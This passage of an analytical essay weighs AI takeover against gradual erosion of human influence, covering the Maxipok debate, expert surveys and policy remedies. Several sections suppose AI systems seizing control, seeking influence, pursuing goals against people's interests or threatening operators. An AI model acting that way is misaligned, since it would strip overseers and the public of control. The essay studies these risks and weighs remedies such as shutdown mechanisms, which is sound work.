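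How people describe a danger can also affect whether it happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A warning that voters will lose influence could instead prevent the loss if it persuaded them to protect that influence, but they might not try if the warning made the loss sound inevitable.

### Futures between wonderful and worthless

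Maxipok makes sense if nearly every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues that it is probably false.

One of its examples is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also be somewhat authoritarian and permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok recommends the world government. To see why this is a mistake, let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The gain from a policy is

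(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where 0 means without the policy and 1 means with it. If a free future is worth 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4. Maxipok counts only the first part.

One of three reasons Forethought considers for believing in Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. For example, very rich people eventually run out of things they want for themselves, so they might come to spend most of their money on doing good, even if they only weakly wish to. Forethought replies that they might instead spend it on endless temples to a favourite god, or on competing to be the richest. A permanent dictator might also know what is good and not care.

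There might instead be a limit to how good a future can be. If a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoilt Earth would come close to that limit, then most futures in which humanity survives might be nearly as good as possible. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. A hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad, so futures could still differ enormously in how terrible they were.

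The remaining possibility is that the best use of resources is so good that every other use is almost worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, which suggests that some experiences are vastly better than others. But our sense of brightness or weight grows much more slowly than the light or the load, and pleasure may work the same way. Even if the best use were vastly better, rival groups might divide up the stars, and the value of the future would then depend on how much went to the groups that used their share well.

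This matters for hyper-optimisers because much of the harm they might do would be partial. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover that leaves nothing of value. If there is no takeover, institutional erosion permanently reduces the value of the future from 100 to 60, which is too small a loss to count as an existential catastrophe on most definitions. The expected value is then 54. A safety programme that cut the chance of takeover to 8% would raise it by 1.2. A law that protected people's influence and raised the 60 to 63 would add 2.7, more than twice as much, but it would count for nothing under Maxipok.

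One could still defend a focus on existential risk by arguing that the effects of every lesser change will fade over millions of years. Forethought answers that a lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. It also points out that if only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, then preventing an AI takeover isn't a priority either, because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation that humans began.

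Forethought would replace existential risk with a wider category of "grand challenges", in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This would avoid an arbitrary line between 89% and 90% of the future's value, and it would certainly include institutional erosion. But nobody can measure a change that small, and a great many political decisions might qualify, which adds to the worry about a label that covers everything.

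### Does the far future distract from the present?

Loi and colleagues work for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, and they want governments to focus on holding companies and public bodies accountable for AI now. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people. The result outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive today, even though the probability comes only from experts' guesses in a survey.

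They argue that this suits AI companies, which lose nothing if the public worries about superintelligence. The companies keep making profits as long as AI stays under control, and profits would no longer matter if it didn't. Stricter rules on discrimination or energy use would cost them money immediately. AlgorithmWatch's own work includes a method for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, and tests of chatbots' safeguards against misinformation about German and Swiss elections.

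In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), who works mostly on existential risk, replies to the charge that this risk distracts from AI's other problems. If the attention available for AI's effects on society were fixed, more for one problem would mean less for another. But news about one danger might also make people care more about the whole subject, and then both problems could get more attention.

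Häggström cites two preliminary studies, neither of which he regards as conclusive. Erich Grunewald examined what happened after two open letters about extreme risks from AI received wide publicity in spring 2023. Attention and resources for AI ethics, which deals with problems such as bias and privacy, rose substantially during the rest of that year. The letters may not have been the cause, because much else was happening in AI at the time. In an experiment by Friedrich, which avoids that problem, people who had read about AI safety concerns then showed more support for dealing with AI ethics problems.

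Even if total attention grows, a minister with one free hour still has to choose whom to meet. Häggström thinks it matters more whether the existential risk is real. If it is not, as critics who call it a ghost story say, time spent on it is wasted. But telling people to stop talking about a real risk is reckless.

The charge of distraction is weaker against the claim about hyper-optimisers than against the takeover argument. Someone who wants to prevent erosion would also want companies to answer for what their software does, and voters to have a say in how the state uses it. The claim is also important without counting trillions of future people, since a loss of influence within fifty years would harm today's children. Some conflict remains, because a rights assessment might stop a welfare office's software from discriminating without slowing the replacement of the office's staff.

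### How researchers have weighed the scenarios

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked specialists how an AI catastrophe would be most likely to happen. They had sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Each assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability between "other scenarios" and five named ones:

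- One hostile superintelligent system quickly takes over the world.
- Many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's "bang".
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in his "whimper", and people permanently lose some influence.
- AI makes a war between humans worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". Despite these similar medians, the researchers disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of researchers gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Most were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

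The "whimper" is the closest of these to institutional erosion, and in 2020 these specialists thought it about as likely a cause as a sudden takeover. The two are different, though, and some respondents may have put erosion by faithful AI under "other scenarios". The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe was also extremely broad. As a reader pointed out, it technically included a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. Clarke and his co-authors advised interpreting the results cautiously.

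No estimate from 2025 or 2026 is comparable. Most newer surveys combine the outcomes that the 2021 survey separated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the results of a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Tim van Erven, who took part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey never specified how extinction would happen. His complaint applies equally to disempowerment, since someone who answered 5% might have been thinking of killer robots or of unemployment.

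The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people attending a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Only 59 people let the organisers publish their answers, and a commenter observed that the group was heavily selected for people who already held similar views.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, do separate the dangers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds, and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from each by 2030, first if nothing changed and then if governments and companies made sensible, affordable efforts to prevent it.

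| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm if nothing changes | With affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures aren't estimates of existential risk. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed with about $125 billion of damage. Five years is also too short for most institutional erosion. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, which may have made them more worried than others would be.

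Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at the individual numbers. Experts considered concentration of power about as dangerous as misaligned AI and slightly harder to reduce, although a gap of two percentage points is too small to mean much. Saeri and colleagues conclude that dangers of this kind should be addressed more through competition policy and labour protections than by developers' safety teams.

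*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that researchers still don't know which scenarios experts find most plausible. A better survey would ask separately about a future in which AI systems disobey their owners and one in which they obey.

### Different dangers, different remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, requiring humans to make certain decisions, and limiting AI systems' ability to own assets. They also want faster, more representative democratic processes and regular measurements of how much influence people still have. Few of these measures would stop a rogue AI system, and most work on AI takeover would do little about the erosion of human influence.

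| Remedy | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on erosion | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does what its operators intend | Prevents it | Small | Employers can replace staff more safely |
| Reliable ways to shut AI down | Large, if used in time | Small, unless people can manage without AI | Whoever controls the switch gains power |
| Competition law | Small | Stops one firm from dominating | Rivals may cut spending on welfare to survive |
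| Taxes on AI and shared ownership | Small | Gives people an income | Depends on a state that still serves them |
| Stronger voting power | Indirect, through better laws | Large, if officials obey the result | AI may manipulate voters |
| Measures of human influence | Some warning | Early warning | Institutions may learn to improve the figures alone |

Some remedies for erosion have to come early. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax the units of text that AI models process, and that they should do so before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

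Remedies for erosion can also interfere with one another. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain in which foreign companies own the AI and earn rent from it, meaning profit beyond what a competitive market would allow. Without intervention, foreign ownership reaches about 69%. Either a tax or stronger competition can reduce it, but competition eliminates the rent that the tax would collect. A government that chose competition would get cheaper AI for its consumers but would have to fund a universal income from another source.

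Research on preventing AI takeover could make the erosion of human influence worse. Nielsen argues that much alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. Similarly, a hospital won't let an unreliable AI system run its wards, so making the system reliable removes one of the main reasons to keep the staff. Because unreliable AI would be dangerous in other ways, this is a reason to pair alignment research with protections for people's influence rather than abandon it.

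Keeping people able to run essential services without AI would help with both gradual disempowerment and AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues said little in their paper about how the two are related, but one of them later wrote that gradual disempowerment is worth studying partly because it makes takeover more likely. If a power company's engineers can still run the grid by hand, a rogue system has less to threaten them with, and the company has a reason to keep listening to them. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly in case an enemy disabled GPS. A navy can order its officers to learn, but a firm that keeps spare engineers has higher costs than its rivals, so the law would probably have to require all of them to do it.

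A powerful central authority is a much riskier remedy. A world body that controlled all advanced AI could halt dangerous training and set minimum welfare standards for every firm, which would weaken the competition that drives both dangers. But, like any world government, it could become a tyranny. If competition had a 10% chance of ruining the future, creating the authority would be worth the risk if it had a 4% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, but worse than doing nothing if that chance were 15%.

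Forethought suggests that major international laws should expire unless governments vote to renew them, which would make a bad authority less likely to be permanent. Expiry dates have a mixed record. In 2001, the US Congress gave 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions an expiry date. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020.
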